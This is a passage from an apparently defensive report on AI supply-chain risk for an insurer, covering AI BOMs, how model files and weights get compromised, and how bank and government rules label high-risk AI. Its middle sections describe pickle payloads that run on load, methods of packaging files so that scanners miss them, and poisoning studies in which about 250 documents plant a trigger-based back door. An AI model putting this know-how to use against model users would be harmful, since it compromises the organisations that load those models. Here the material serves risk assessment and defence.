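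These margins are weak evidence of how well the format would work in practice, because Dutta and Moharir chose both the scenarios and the capabilities, and 13 of the 16 capabilities are things only their own format records. The comparison shows that older formats have no place for facts such as the scope of an agent's credentials, but not that reviewers who have those facts prevent more harm.

Seven of the 13 agents met the rule for priority review, but only AutoGPT, with 71, scored in the "high" band. None scored "critical", and the other twelve fell into the two bands between "low" and "high". Dutta and Moharir then scored the agents with a second formula, which ranked them in a fairly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical orders). But the two formulas gave the same label to only six of the 13 agents (46%). They conclude that the labels need calibration, ideally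 by human reviewers, and that the score is best for sorting agents and noticing changes. Nobody compared either formula's results with actual damage or with experts' rankings, so even agreement on the order would show only that the formulas are consistent with each other.

They also made 33 changes to the records, such as adding a tool, removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their software identified all of them. This was not technically difficult, because the software compared two structured files, and it would miss any change that nobody declared. The comparison is still useful for keeping a ranking up to date, because an agent given broader credentials can become much more dangerous even if its model and software packages stay the same. The insurer could require a new consequence rating whenever a field such as credentials changes.

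The records also suggest that many agents would further delay an already slow investigation. Coding agents averaged 34.6 and document-retrieval agents 21.0 on a 100-point scale for how well an organisation could reconstruct an incident. Poor logs make it harder to establish which payments or emails were the attacker's, so the insurer should consider log quality when estimating how long it would take to reverse the damage.

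### What an AI BOM leaves out

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group decided against a separate element for autonomy, but acknowledged that one could "help to assess the impact of a potentially damaging compromise", particularly as agents develop. It also noted that jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently, including through safety requirements. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the omission a point worth monitoring.

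An AI BOM that follows the G7 list contains some evidence of how much damage a compromised model could do, but reviewers cannot judge any of the six criteria from it alone.

| Criterion | What the G7 elements may provide | What the insurer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of data | Sensitivity of datasets; how the system uses data | Which of its own data the model can reach |
| Weight in decisions | A link to documentation on effects on decision-making | Whether staff check the output |
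| Authority to act | External services the system connects to; access controls | Actual permissions and enforced approvals |
| Importance of the function | Intended area of application | What the system does for the insurer |
| Dependent systems | Components of this system; model lineage | Other systems that use the same components |
| Detection and reversal | Security controls; time taken to resolve incidents | Its own checks and means of recovery |

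The gap is widest for agents. An AI BOM might show that an agent connects to the payment system, but it doesn't have to specify whether the agent can only read past payments or also make new ones. Someone ranking agents from their AI BOMs alone could therefore rank a read-only agent the same as one that can make payments.

An autonomy field in the AI BOM would have helped somewhat, but a supplier could use it to describe only what its agent is capable of doing or how it behaves with the default settings. Two insurers could receive identical AI BOMs for the same agent, and one might let it look up payments while the other lets it make them. Only the insurers know which permissions they granted, so those permissions belong in the inventory even if the AI BOM has an autonomy field.

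## Which models are most likely to be compromised?

The insurer judged consequence by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model, but to judge likelihood it has to consider how the attacker could have gained that control. The two main routes are hiding code in the model's files and altering its parameters or training data so that it behaves badly, and each has its own warning signs.

### Publishers and suppliers

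A model from an unknown account deserves suspicion, but a famous organisation's name is reassuring only if the account really belongs to it. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository (a project page with its files) topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. It installed a program that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours.

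Much of that popularity was probably fake. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* cites an analysis by the security firm HiddenLayer, which found that 657 of the 667 likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two patterns. For 504 likes, the account name was a first name, a last name and three digits, and for the other 153 it was an adjective, a noun and four digits. The attackers had probably inflated the downloads too, so neither number is a good reason to lower a model's likelihood rating. It is safer to start at the publisher's own website and follow its link to the hub.

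A genuine account can also publish a malicious model if somebody steals its access token, which works like a password. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports 524 Hugging Face tokens leaked in public software repositories, of which 454 (87%) still worked. Some of these tokens may let their holder alter an organisation's models, though the count doesn't show that anyone did so. A verified identity therefore protects better against impostors than against thieves. NCSC New Zealand calls using trusted sources a simple and effective precaution that does not eliminate all risk.

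For commercial suppliers, the same guidance recommends reviewing security practices, vulnerability handling and overall track record. The number of published vulnerabilities is a poor measure of a supplier's security, because a company that looks for flaws and reports them will have a higher count than a company that does neither. Severity ratings can also mislead. JFrog re-examined 28 flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database had rated critical and agreed with the rating for only one, although JFrog sells tools for filtering such alerts and so has an interest in finding the ratings exaggerated. How quickly a supplier told customers about past incidents, and what it changed afterwards, is probably more informative than vulnerability counts or severity ratings.

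### File formats and accompanying code

Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects, and a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them. These instructions can import a function from the software on the computer and call it with whatever inputs the file supplies. Legitimate files use these instructions to rebuild the model, but an attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone uses the model.

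Weight-only formats such as Safetensors avoid this by storing numbers and labels in a fixed layout, with no instructions to run. Other formats carry intermediate risk. The table follows JFrog (2025), except for the last row.

| Format | When an attack in the file can take effect |
|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch and Joblib files | When the model loads |
| TensorFlow formats (H5, Keras, SavedModel) | When it loads or when it answers |
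| GGUF | When it answers |
| ONNX | When it answers, through a back door in the model's structure |
| Safetensors | The format leaves no room for code, but the weights can still contain a back door |

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups GGUF with the safer formats, which seems to contradict the table. But it covers loading, whereas JFrog also considers what happens when the model runs.

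Pickle has become less common among new models but is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The format is therefore unusual enough to raise a new model's risk rating, but it shows only that the file could carry hostile code.

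Older models are a bigger problem. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models were still increasing, and that publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it. Many publishers never convert their models. Hugging Face has a tool that offers them a converted copy, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that publishers had not merged 83.5% of its proposals. Because one repository may hold both versions, the insurer should record which file its application loads.

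The risk also depends on the software that opens the file. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) describes a flaw in Keras, a popular AI library, that let a model's custom layers run code despite the library's security features. It was the only flaw whose critical rating JFrog upheld. An old copy of such a library makes every model it loads more likely to be compromised.

Some models also need their own Python scripts, even if their weights are in a safe format. Users of Hugging Face's Transformers library allow these scripts to run with the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1 as a model whose repository includes such a script, and explains that the script runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. Legitimate models with unusual designs use the setting too. The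 insurer's engineers can search their code for it in a few minutes, and any use they find should raise the model's rating until somebody has read the script.

### What scans of Hugging Face found

Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions without running the files. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the hub uses its own scanner and outside ones because some file formats can run arbitrary code. The published results look less alarming when one considers what each scan counted.

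| Scan | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | More than 400,000 models | 3,354 able to run code |
| Protect AI, to 1 April 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models |
| JFrog, 2025 | Hugging Face, which gained 1.4 million models that year | 495 malicious models |
| Qin and colleagues, models created July 2025 to June 2026 | 8,859 files with a pickle scan result from the hub | 21 labelled "unsafe", all harmless |

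The 352,000 issues come to about seven per affected model. If each affected model has its own repository, Protect AI flagged something in 3.7% of repositories. That share can include harmless models, because Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe "regardless of intent". JFrog counted only models with a working payload, such as code that steals credentials or gives an attacker remote control. This difference in what they counted is the main reason the two totals differ by a factor of about 100.

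A common false alarm involves `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO image-recognition models also need it to load. Scanners that look only for the function's name flag both uses. JFrog reported in March 2025 that more than 96% of the pickle models marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face were false positives, including a test file whose name labeled it a benign false positive.

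JFrog was promoting a competing scanner, but later academic work is consistent with its findings. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files labelled "unsafe" in their sample and found nothing malicious. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a result, were labelled "caution", which is too many for the label to help much with ranking.

Scanners also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues tested three widely used scanners, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, on seven files packaged so that the AI library would find the hidden pickle instructions but a scanner would not. None of the three could scan any of the files. The researchers then built two attacks that first change a lookup table, so that a harmless-looking code number later retrieves a dangerous function. ModelScan finished scanning both files and flagged neither.

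Scanning a model file may reveal little if the malicious content is in another file. JFrog describes a model that the hub marked as safe, although loading it made the computer download and open a second, malicious model.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces what a pickle file would do and uses a language model to check whether those actions fit normal loading. In testing, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. The researchers assembled the test set and included their own attacks, so DITTO may miss attacks by others.

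Even an error rate that low produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. If 10 in every 10,000 pickle files were malicious, DITTO would catch all 10 but also flag about 70 harmless files, so only one alarm in eight would be real. PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4% of the benign files it scanned in an earlier test by the same researchers. At that rate, it would flag more than 2,500 harmless files.

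A flag therefore justifies inspecting a model but is only weak evidence that it is compromised. A clean result should lower the rating only slightly, and only for hidden code, because these pickle scanners do not check the weights for back doors. The hub itself can also be breached, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. After such an intrusion, an organisation that relies on one hub for its models, hashes and scan results may have to question all three.

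### Lineage and versions

A model can inherit a back door from any of its ancestors. Merging models, which combines the parameters of several into one, increases the risk. If each of four parent models had an independent 1% chance of containing a back door, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. The back door might not survive the merge, and NCSC New Zealand lists further training among the techniques that can reduce some kinds of tampering. But reviewers can't count on either, particularly if the model's page doesn't name its parents.

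Volunteers often convert a well-known model to another format, or compress it to run on a smaller computer, and re-upload the result under their own account. The new file has a different hash, so the insurer can't check it against the original's hash. The insurer has to either trust the volunteer as well as the original publisher or repeat the conversion itself, which is often feasible because the conversion tools are usually public.

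An application that requests a model by name alone will usually receive the latest version. Anyone who takes over the account that publishes the model can then attack the insurer by replacing the files, without persuading anyone to download anything new. Pinning, which means specifying the exact revision to load, prevents this. It is especially important for models that come with scripts, because the application could otherwise run a newer script than the one that was reviewed.

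Scanning each update offers weaker protection than pinning a version. In a JFrog survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals, 26% said their organisation automatically accepts new versions of public software packages if scans pass. Applied to models, that policy would let through anything the scanner missed. Pinning also blocks fixes, so somebody has to review new versions from time to time.

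### Training data that outsiders can edit

Developers collect much of their training text from websites that anyone can write on, including attackers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough to teach the behavior at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

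A model's large size is therefore no reason to lower its likelihood rating. A bigger training set may offer more places to plant 250 documents. A publisher's reputation is also less useful to the insurer for judging the risk of data poisoning than for judging the risk of hidden code. A careful company can protect its files and accounts, but it cannot read every web page in its training data, so it may publish a poisoned model without knowing it.

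The experiment has limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, but an attacker who wanted a model to approve certain claims might need more documents or a cleverer method. The largest commercial models are far bigger than 13 billion parameters, and their developers filter data and train the model further before release. The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. NCSC New Zealand states that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name an affected model or say how common this is.

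Smaller datasets may be easier for an attacker to reach. The insurer trained its adapter on customers' letters, and anyone can send it a letter. Before using such letters, it could check for many similar letters from new customers, or for odd phrases that recur across unrelated claims. If a dataset consists of web links, whoever controls a linked site can change its content after the dataset's publisher has checked it. For its rating, the insurer can ask who could add or change the data, and whether anyone reviewed it afterwards.

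### What developers report

Reports from developers show which components cause trouble in daily work. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million discussions from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects. Using keywords and a trained classifier, they found 312,868 that appeared to concern security. They read a sample of 753, removed posts that the classifier had wrongly included, and identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution in the rest. One post could raise several issues.

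| Theme | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Software accounts for 62% of the issues, but the definition of security covers accidents as well as attacks. The largest group, with 325 mentions, is compatibility faults, such as a crash caused by the wrong file type. Without that group, software would still account for just over half. Unsafe loading of files such as pickles came up 85 times.

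We can't conclude from these numbers that attackers leave models and data alone, because developers notice a crash at once, but a good back door causes no visible problem for them to discuss. Popular models also get more attention. Base models averaged 2.55 security reports each, compared with 1.69 for models derived from them, a difference Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the wider use of base models. An insurer that treated a lack of reports as a sign of safety would therefore favor models that hardly anyone had examined.

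The study gives the insurer reason to include ordinary software when it rates a model. In one case it describes, attackers tampered with the software package for Ultralytics, a family of image-recognition models, so that it installed cryptocurrency miners. Someone who checked only the weights would have missed this. Official vulnerability lists would not have helped with most of the problems in the study, since only 320 of the 312,868 discussions were linked to an entry in the standard public catalogue. Many of the rest were probably too minor to qualify, but project discussions are still worth searching before adopting a model.

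### Hosted, open-weight and in-house models

How much the insurer can check depends on how it obtained the model. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download and run. An in-house model is one the insurer trained itself, though often from someone else's base model.

| What to check | Hosted model | Open-weight model | In-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Supplier named in the contract | Account on the hub, which may be an impostor's | Own staff, plus the publisher of any base model |
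| Hidden code in files | Cannot scan the model's files | Can scan them before loading | Can scan them and choose a safe format |
| Changes of version | Depends on the supplier's version numbers and notices | Can pin a revision and compare hashes | Can control through its own records |
| Training data | Supplier's statements | Publisher's statements, sometimes the data itself | Own data, but rarely the base model's |
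| Behaviour | Can test through the service | Can test, and examine the weights | Can test, and examine the weights |
| Security of the developer | Can ask for audit rights and evidence | Often little to go on | Can inspect directly |

The clear advantage of hosting is that the insurer never opens the model's file, so any code hidden there would run on the supplier's computers. The insurer's data may still be at risk there. The insurer can do little to detect tampered behaviour beyond sending test questions, and it is unlikely to guess a secret trigger. NCSC New Zealand recommends negotiating security requirements and audit rights early, but a small customer may not get them from a large supplier.

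Open weights give the customer more to examine, but that helps only if someone examines them. In JFrog's survey, 53% of organisations ran AI models on their own systems in some form, and 97% claimed to have certified model governance. The 97% figure is hard to take at face value, and it doesn't show how many of those organisations scan files or pin versions.

In-house models vary most in how likely they are to be compromised. A model that predicts the cost of storm damage, trained from scratch on the insurer's own claims, doesn't build on an unknown model or use web text, although it still depends on outside libraries. An adapter on a downloaded base model is subject to all the doubts about that base model. Reviewers should therefore not lower a model's risk rating for being "in-house" until somebody has checked whether it was trained from scratch or from an existing model.

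### How far likelihood can be estimated

Nobody can yet give a reliable probability that a particular model is compromised. If all 495 malicious models in JFrog's count were among the 1.4 million that Hugging Face gained in 2025, they would make up about 1 in 2,800. That rate is only a rough guide because some of the 495 may be older, JFrog will have missed other malicious models, and a company that downloads only from established publishers is not choosing at random. There is not even a rough count of models with back doors in their weights or of compromised hosted models.

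The insurer can still give a coarse rating by marking each route as open, partly closed or closed, and noting whether it has checked this itself or is relying on what someone else has said.

| Model | Hidden code | Tampered behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee's download from an unknown account, in pickle format and unpinned | Open | Open |
| Hosted model for customer letters | Closed on the insurer's computers; supplier's word for its own | Partly closed, on the supplier's word |
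| Storm-damage model, trained from scratch and saved in Safetensors | Closed for the weights file, if the insurer has also checked its libraries | Partly closed, because few people can change the data |

The insurer should not add up warning signs as if each were independent evidence. An unknown account, a missing parent model and an old file format often occur together because a hobbyist uploaded the model in a hurry, so counting a point for each would overstate the danger. A determined attacker would try to avoid every obvious sign, and would have more reason to do so for a model that approves payments than for one that drafts menus. The ratings are therefore better at identifying careless sourcing than a targeted attack.

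Some warning signs take less time to remove than to assess. NCSC New Zealand notes that safer file formats rarely have significant downsides, and pinning a version usually takes one line of code. If the original publisher offers the trainee's model in Safetensors, the insurer should switch to that copy before spending time assessing the current one.

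## How do bank supervisors and lawmakers decide which AI is high-risk?

Judging damage and likelihood for every model takes work, and existing risk labels might reduce it. Banks have rated their models for years under guidance from their supervisors, and newer laws and government rules label certain uses of AI "high-risk" or "high-impact". The insurer could document the models with such a label first, but whether that would work depends on what kind of harm each authority had in mind.

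### US guidance for banks

Banks use models to price loans, estimate losses and detect money laundering, and a wrong estimate can be expensive. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on this problem. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

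Bank supervisors define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, for example when a bank makes a bad decision because of a model's output. The risk depends partly on the model itself, including how complex it is, how many assumptions it makes and how good its input data are. It also depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the output matters to business decisions, and a bank can measure it by things such as the size of the portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a judgement about what the bank uses the model for and how important that use is. Models that help to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.

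A model that estimates losses on a $20 billion mortgage portfolio is material because of its exposure. A model that covers a tiny portfolio could still be material because of its purpose, for example if it supplies figures that the bank must report to its regulator. The bank may decide that a model predicting how many customers will visit a branch on Friday is immaterial. It then only has to keep track of the model and watch for changes that would make it matter more, such as a decision to close branches based on its forecasts.

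A material model needs closer oversight, mostly in validation, which means checking that the model performs as expected and finding its limits. Validation should be more rigorous for more material models and should normally happen before a model is used. SR 26-2 has only one short paragraph on documentation, which explains that adequate records help a bank to keep operating, follow up recommendations and fix faulty models. The paragraph doesn't link the amount of documentation to materiality, so a bank that has identified its ten most material models won't learn from the guidance how much to write down about each.

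The agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The new guidance's biggest limitation for a supply-chain review is that a footnote excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing to include. Other AI remains covered, such as a conventional machine-learning model that predicts loan defaults. Banks have to work out suitable controls for the excluded tools themselves. The agencies also planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these two kinds, according to the bulletin that announced the guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). A bank that used its list of material models as its security list would therefore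 omit its chatbots, coding assistants and agents.

### Canada and the UK

SR 26-2 is written for banks, and the UK's equivalent explicitly excludes insurers. A Canadian insurer, however, would have to follow *Guideline E-23* (2025) from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks, insurers and trust companies in Canada. The guideline takes effect for all three on 1 May 2027.

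OSFI expects an institution to rate each model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before safeguards. The rating reflects how vulnerable the model is to going wrong and how material the effects would be. It should draw on numbers, such as the size and growth of the portfolio or the potential operational, security or financial impact, and on judgements about factors such as the model's purpose, complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. The rating can be provisional until a reviewer confirms it.

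Unlike its US counterparts, OSFI explicitly makes a model's documentation depend on its risk rating. The rating also determines how often and how thoroughly the model is reviewed and monitored, and how senior its approver must be. OSFI does not expect banks to base these decisions on residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. This protects against the common mistake of lowering a dangerous model's rating because of its safeguards and then no longer checking whether they work.

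The full inventory covers only models with non-negligible risk. For each of these, OSFI wants 17 facts, including the version, dependencies, data sources and approved uses. For every other model the institution identifies, OSFI wants only six: an ID, a name and description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and an origin. The shorter list saves a lot of work, but it omits the version and parent model, which an insurer would still need in a supply-chain incident.

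In the letter accompanying *Guideline E-23*, the regulator OSFI answered an industry question about whether low-risk uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents, could be exempt from the requirements for critical models. OSFI left the rating to each institution, based on how it uses the model. It made no exception for models whose suppliers refuse to share documentation, and held the institution responsible for obtaining enough of it. OSFI also warned that a model outside the normal production environment may deserve a higher rating than expected, because the usual controls may not apply there.

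In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A firm rates each model for materiality and complexity, and uses the resulting tiers to decide which models to validate first and how strictly to control them. Someone independent should reassess the tier during validation. By August 2026, the rulebook entry for SS1/23 carried a notice that the statement had changed, so a firm should use the current text on the Bank of England's website rather than the 2023 version described here.

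| | US: SR 26-2 | Canada: E-23 | UK: SS1/23 (2023 text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rating considers | Exposure and purpose, alongside the model's own weaknesses | Vulnerabilities and material impact | Materiality and complexity |
| What it affects | Mainly testing, validation and monitoring | Review, documentation, approval and monitoring | Validation and other controls |
| What the inventory covers | Models in use or under development, in varying detail | Models with non-negligible risk, plus six facts about the others | All models in use, under development or retired |
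| Generative AI | Excluded | Included | No exclusion if it informs business decisions |

For the last entry, the regulator's own web page on the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) confirms that the principles apply regardless of technology.

A security team can partly reuse the way all three schemes rate consequence. A model that affects 400,000 customers matters more than one that affects 400, whether the danger is a bad assumption or an attacker. The schemes also account for the possibility that models fail together. The Federal Reserve wants banks to consider the data and methods that models share, and the Prudential Regulation Authority wants one inventory for the whole firm to help reveal direct and indirect dependencies between models.

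Their judgement of likelihood is much less useful for security, because they mainly consider how a model could be wrong by accident. Each scheme rates complex models as riskier because they are harder to check. A complex model in a safe format from a careful publisher can therefore be rated riskier than a very simple storm-damage model in a pickle file with malicious code. OSFI handles cybersecurity mostly through a separate risk assessment before deployment, for which it refers institutions to other guidelines. A bank security team that reads only the model's risk rating could miss that assessment.

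### The OCC's framework for generative AI and agents

OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin published on 4 November, gives OCC examiners a framework to help them assess generative and agentic AI, which the US agencies had excluded less than seven months earlier. Following an executive order, the US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean what it previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers the chatbots and agents that banks already use.

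OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify a system by those consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Such an agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2, because the definition excludes software that only follows fixed rules.

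The OCC's framework gives four tiers as an illustration. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), tier 4 is for systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists the factors an examiner might consider, including whether anyone can reverse a decision, what the system has permission to do and whether it came from a third party. The OCC does not prescribe a scoring formula or a fixed set of controls for each tier.

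These factors come closer to a security ranking than anything in the three model-risk schemes. They overlap with the consequence criteria an insurer would use, and provenance gives some indication of likelihood. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface (everything an attacker could try to exploit) and may link provenance to each entry in its inventory. But "third party" is a crude test, because an in-house model may be built on a download of unknown origin.

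The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC tells examiners not to expect banks to assess themselves against it. It may still influence what banks record, because examiners can use it to choose their questions. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from October, describes US regulators asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed models, what limits they place on agents and whether they can audit an agent's decisions. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. If the report is accurate, a bank that doesn't know which models its agents use will have trouble telling regulators whether any were developed in China.

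### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a law, with fines for breaking it, and it classifies AI systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do. A system can be high-risk in either of two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device or a lift. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

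- biometrics, such as recognising people from their faces
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- education and vocational training
- employment, including the selection of job applicants
- access to essential services, including credit scoring and some insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

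A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A system that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify for this exception. But a system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance or behaviour.

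This makes sense for protecting the people affected, but it produces odd results as a security ranking. The insurer's model for pricing life insurance is high-risk because the law lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that pays claims for damaged cars is not on the list, even if it can send out millions without approval. The model that detects intruders on the insurer's network is not listed either, and the Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Security agencies, by contrast, tell organisations to prioritise critical security functions. The CV converter may also be legally exempt, even though it opens files from strangers all day and any of them could be malicious.

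High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity article includes attempts to poison training data or pre-trained components, so the law covers supply-chain attacks, but only for systems already classed as high-risk for other reasons.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, must also prepare technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's purpose and version, its architecture, the origin and preparation of its training data, any pre-trained systems from third parties, the tests and the cybersecurity measures. An insurer that builds a hiring model for its own use counts as a provider. If it buys one, the supplier must write the documentation, and the insurer has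 other duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system.

The original deadlines for high-risk systems were August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for products. In 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed them.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
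| Products and safety components under existing EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Plans written before the amendment may still contain the old dates. An insurer following such a plan could put its hiring model first to meet a deadline that has since been postponed by 16 months.

### US government rules

OMB's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, tells federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. The memo classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil rights, access to jobs and credit, health, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets, including sensitive or classified government information.

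The test depends on how an agency uses a model's output. A model that makes a benefit decision will usually receive the label, but one that drafts the letter about it may not. The test mentions infrastructure and strategic assets, which brings it closer to security than the AI Act's list, but an agency still has to determine whether the output is a principal basis for a decision or action. A model with access to classified files could therefore escape the label if it never influences a decision about anyone.

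Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Like the extra inventory questions for high-impact AI, these practices mostly concern harm to the people affected, so an agency could follow all of them and still not know who trained the underlying model.

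Another OMB memo, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (23 January 2026), covers software and hardware security in general. In it, the White House withdrew two earlier memos that had made agencies collect statements from software producers about their security practices, a process OMB called "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of software and hardware, but each now decides what assurance it needs based on its risks and mission.

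M-26-05 contains no list of high-risk products and no scoring method, so an agency can put a coding assistant at the top of its list but can also rank it badly. OMB presents no evidence that the old approach failed or that agencies will choose better by themselves. The memo probably helps ranking most by requiring agencies to keep a complete inventory.

### Does any of this make AI BOMs compulsory?

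Articles about AI supply chains often claim that the EU AI Act or US Executive Order 14028 mandates AI BOMs. Neither does.

The AI Act requires the technical documentation in Annex IV only for high-risk systems, and it doesn't prescribe a machine-readable list of components or a hash for each model file. A company could satisfy the annex with a long written report. An AI BOM would help it gather some of the information, which may be the source of the claim that the Act requires one. Providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties under the Act. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up an SBOM. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level software dependencies, but the requirement doesn't mention training data or model lineage.

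As *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* explains, Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 instructed NIST to issue guidance on strengthening the software supply chain. The order asked for this guidance to cover giving buyers an SBOM, which did a lot to promote SBOMs for ordinary software. M-22-18, the 2022 memo that put the guidance into practice, did not strictly require agencies to obtain SBOMs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). Many articles suggest the memo was stricter than that. M-26-05 has since withdrawn it. An agency may now write a contract that entitles it to a current SBOM on request, and for a cloud service the SBOM should describe the environment in which the service runs.

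A supplier to the US government may have to provide an SBOM because its contract requires one. An insurer making the case for AI BOMs to its board would do better to argue that they speed up the response to an attack. If it argues that they are a general legal duty, it risks losing the argument when a lawyer checks the claim.

### Trying the labels on two models

Suppose the insurer's staff trained a model from scratch on the insurer's records to rank job applicants, and saved it in Safetensors. The model runs on a computer with no connection to other systems. A personnel officer copies the applications onto that computer and reads the results from the screen.

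The insurer also rents a coding assistant, which can change the software that runs its live systems. The assistant's changes take effect without a person's approval. A supplier hosts the model and updates it from time to time.

No single organisation would fall under all the rules in this table, but it gives the likely result if each one applied.

| Rule | Hiring model | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
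| SR 26-2 | Covered, but probably of low materiality because it has little to do with financial risk | Excluded as generative AI |
| E-23 | Regulatory risk may raise its rating | Autonomy and potential security impact may raise its rating |
| SS1/23 (2023 text) | Probably low, because it hardly affects solvency | Unclear, because its output may not inform a business decision |
| OCC framework | Largely outside, as neither generative nor agentic | Probably tier 1 if it can affect customers or payments |
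| EU AI Act | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| M-25-21 | High-impact if its output is a principal basis for hiring | Usually not high-impact |
| M-26-05 | Agency decides | Agency decides |

An attacker who controlled the hiring model could favour or reject certain applicants, which would seriously wrong them and might break the law. But the attacker would first need to reach an isolated computer or tamper with the insurer's records. Even then, the model has no connection that could be used to send the applications to anyone or attack other systems.

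An attacker who controlled the coding assistant could insert a flaw into the claims-payment software, copy any passwords left in the code and do the same in every other program the assistant can change. The insurer would have no model file to scan and might not notice the attack until money was missing. For supply-chain security, the coding assistant should rank first by a wide margin. The AI Act and, in most cases, M-25-21 would reverse that order.

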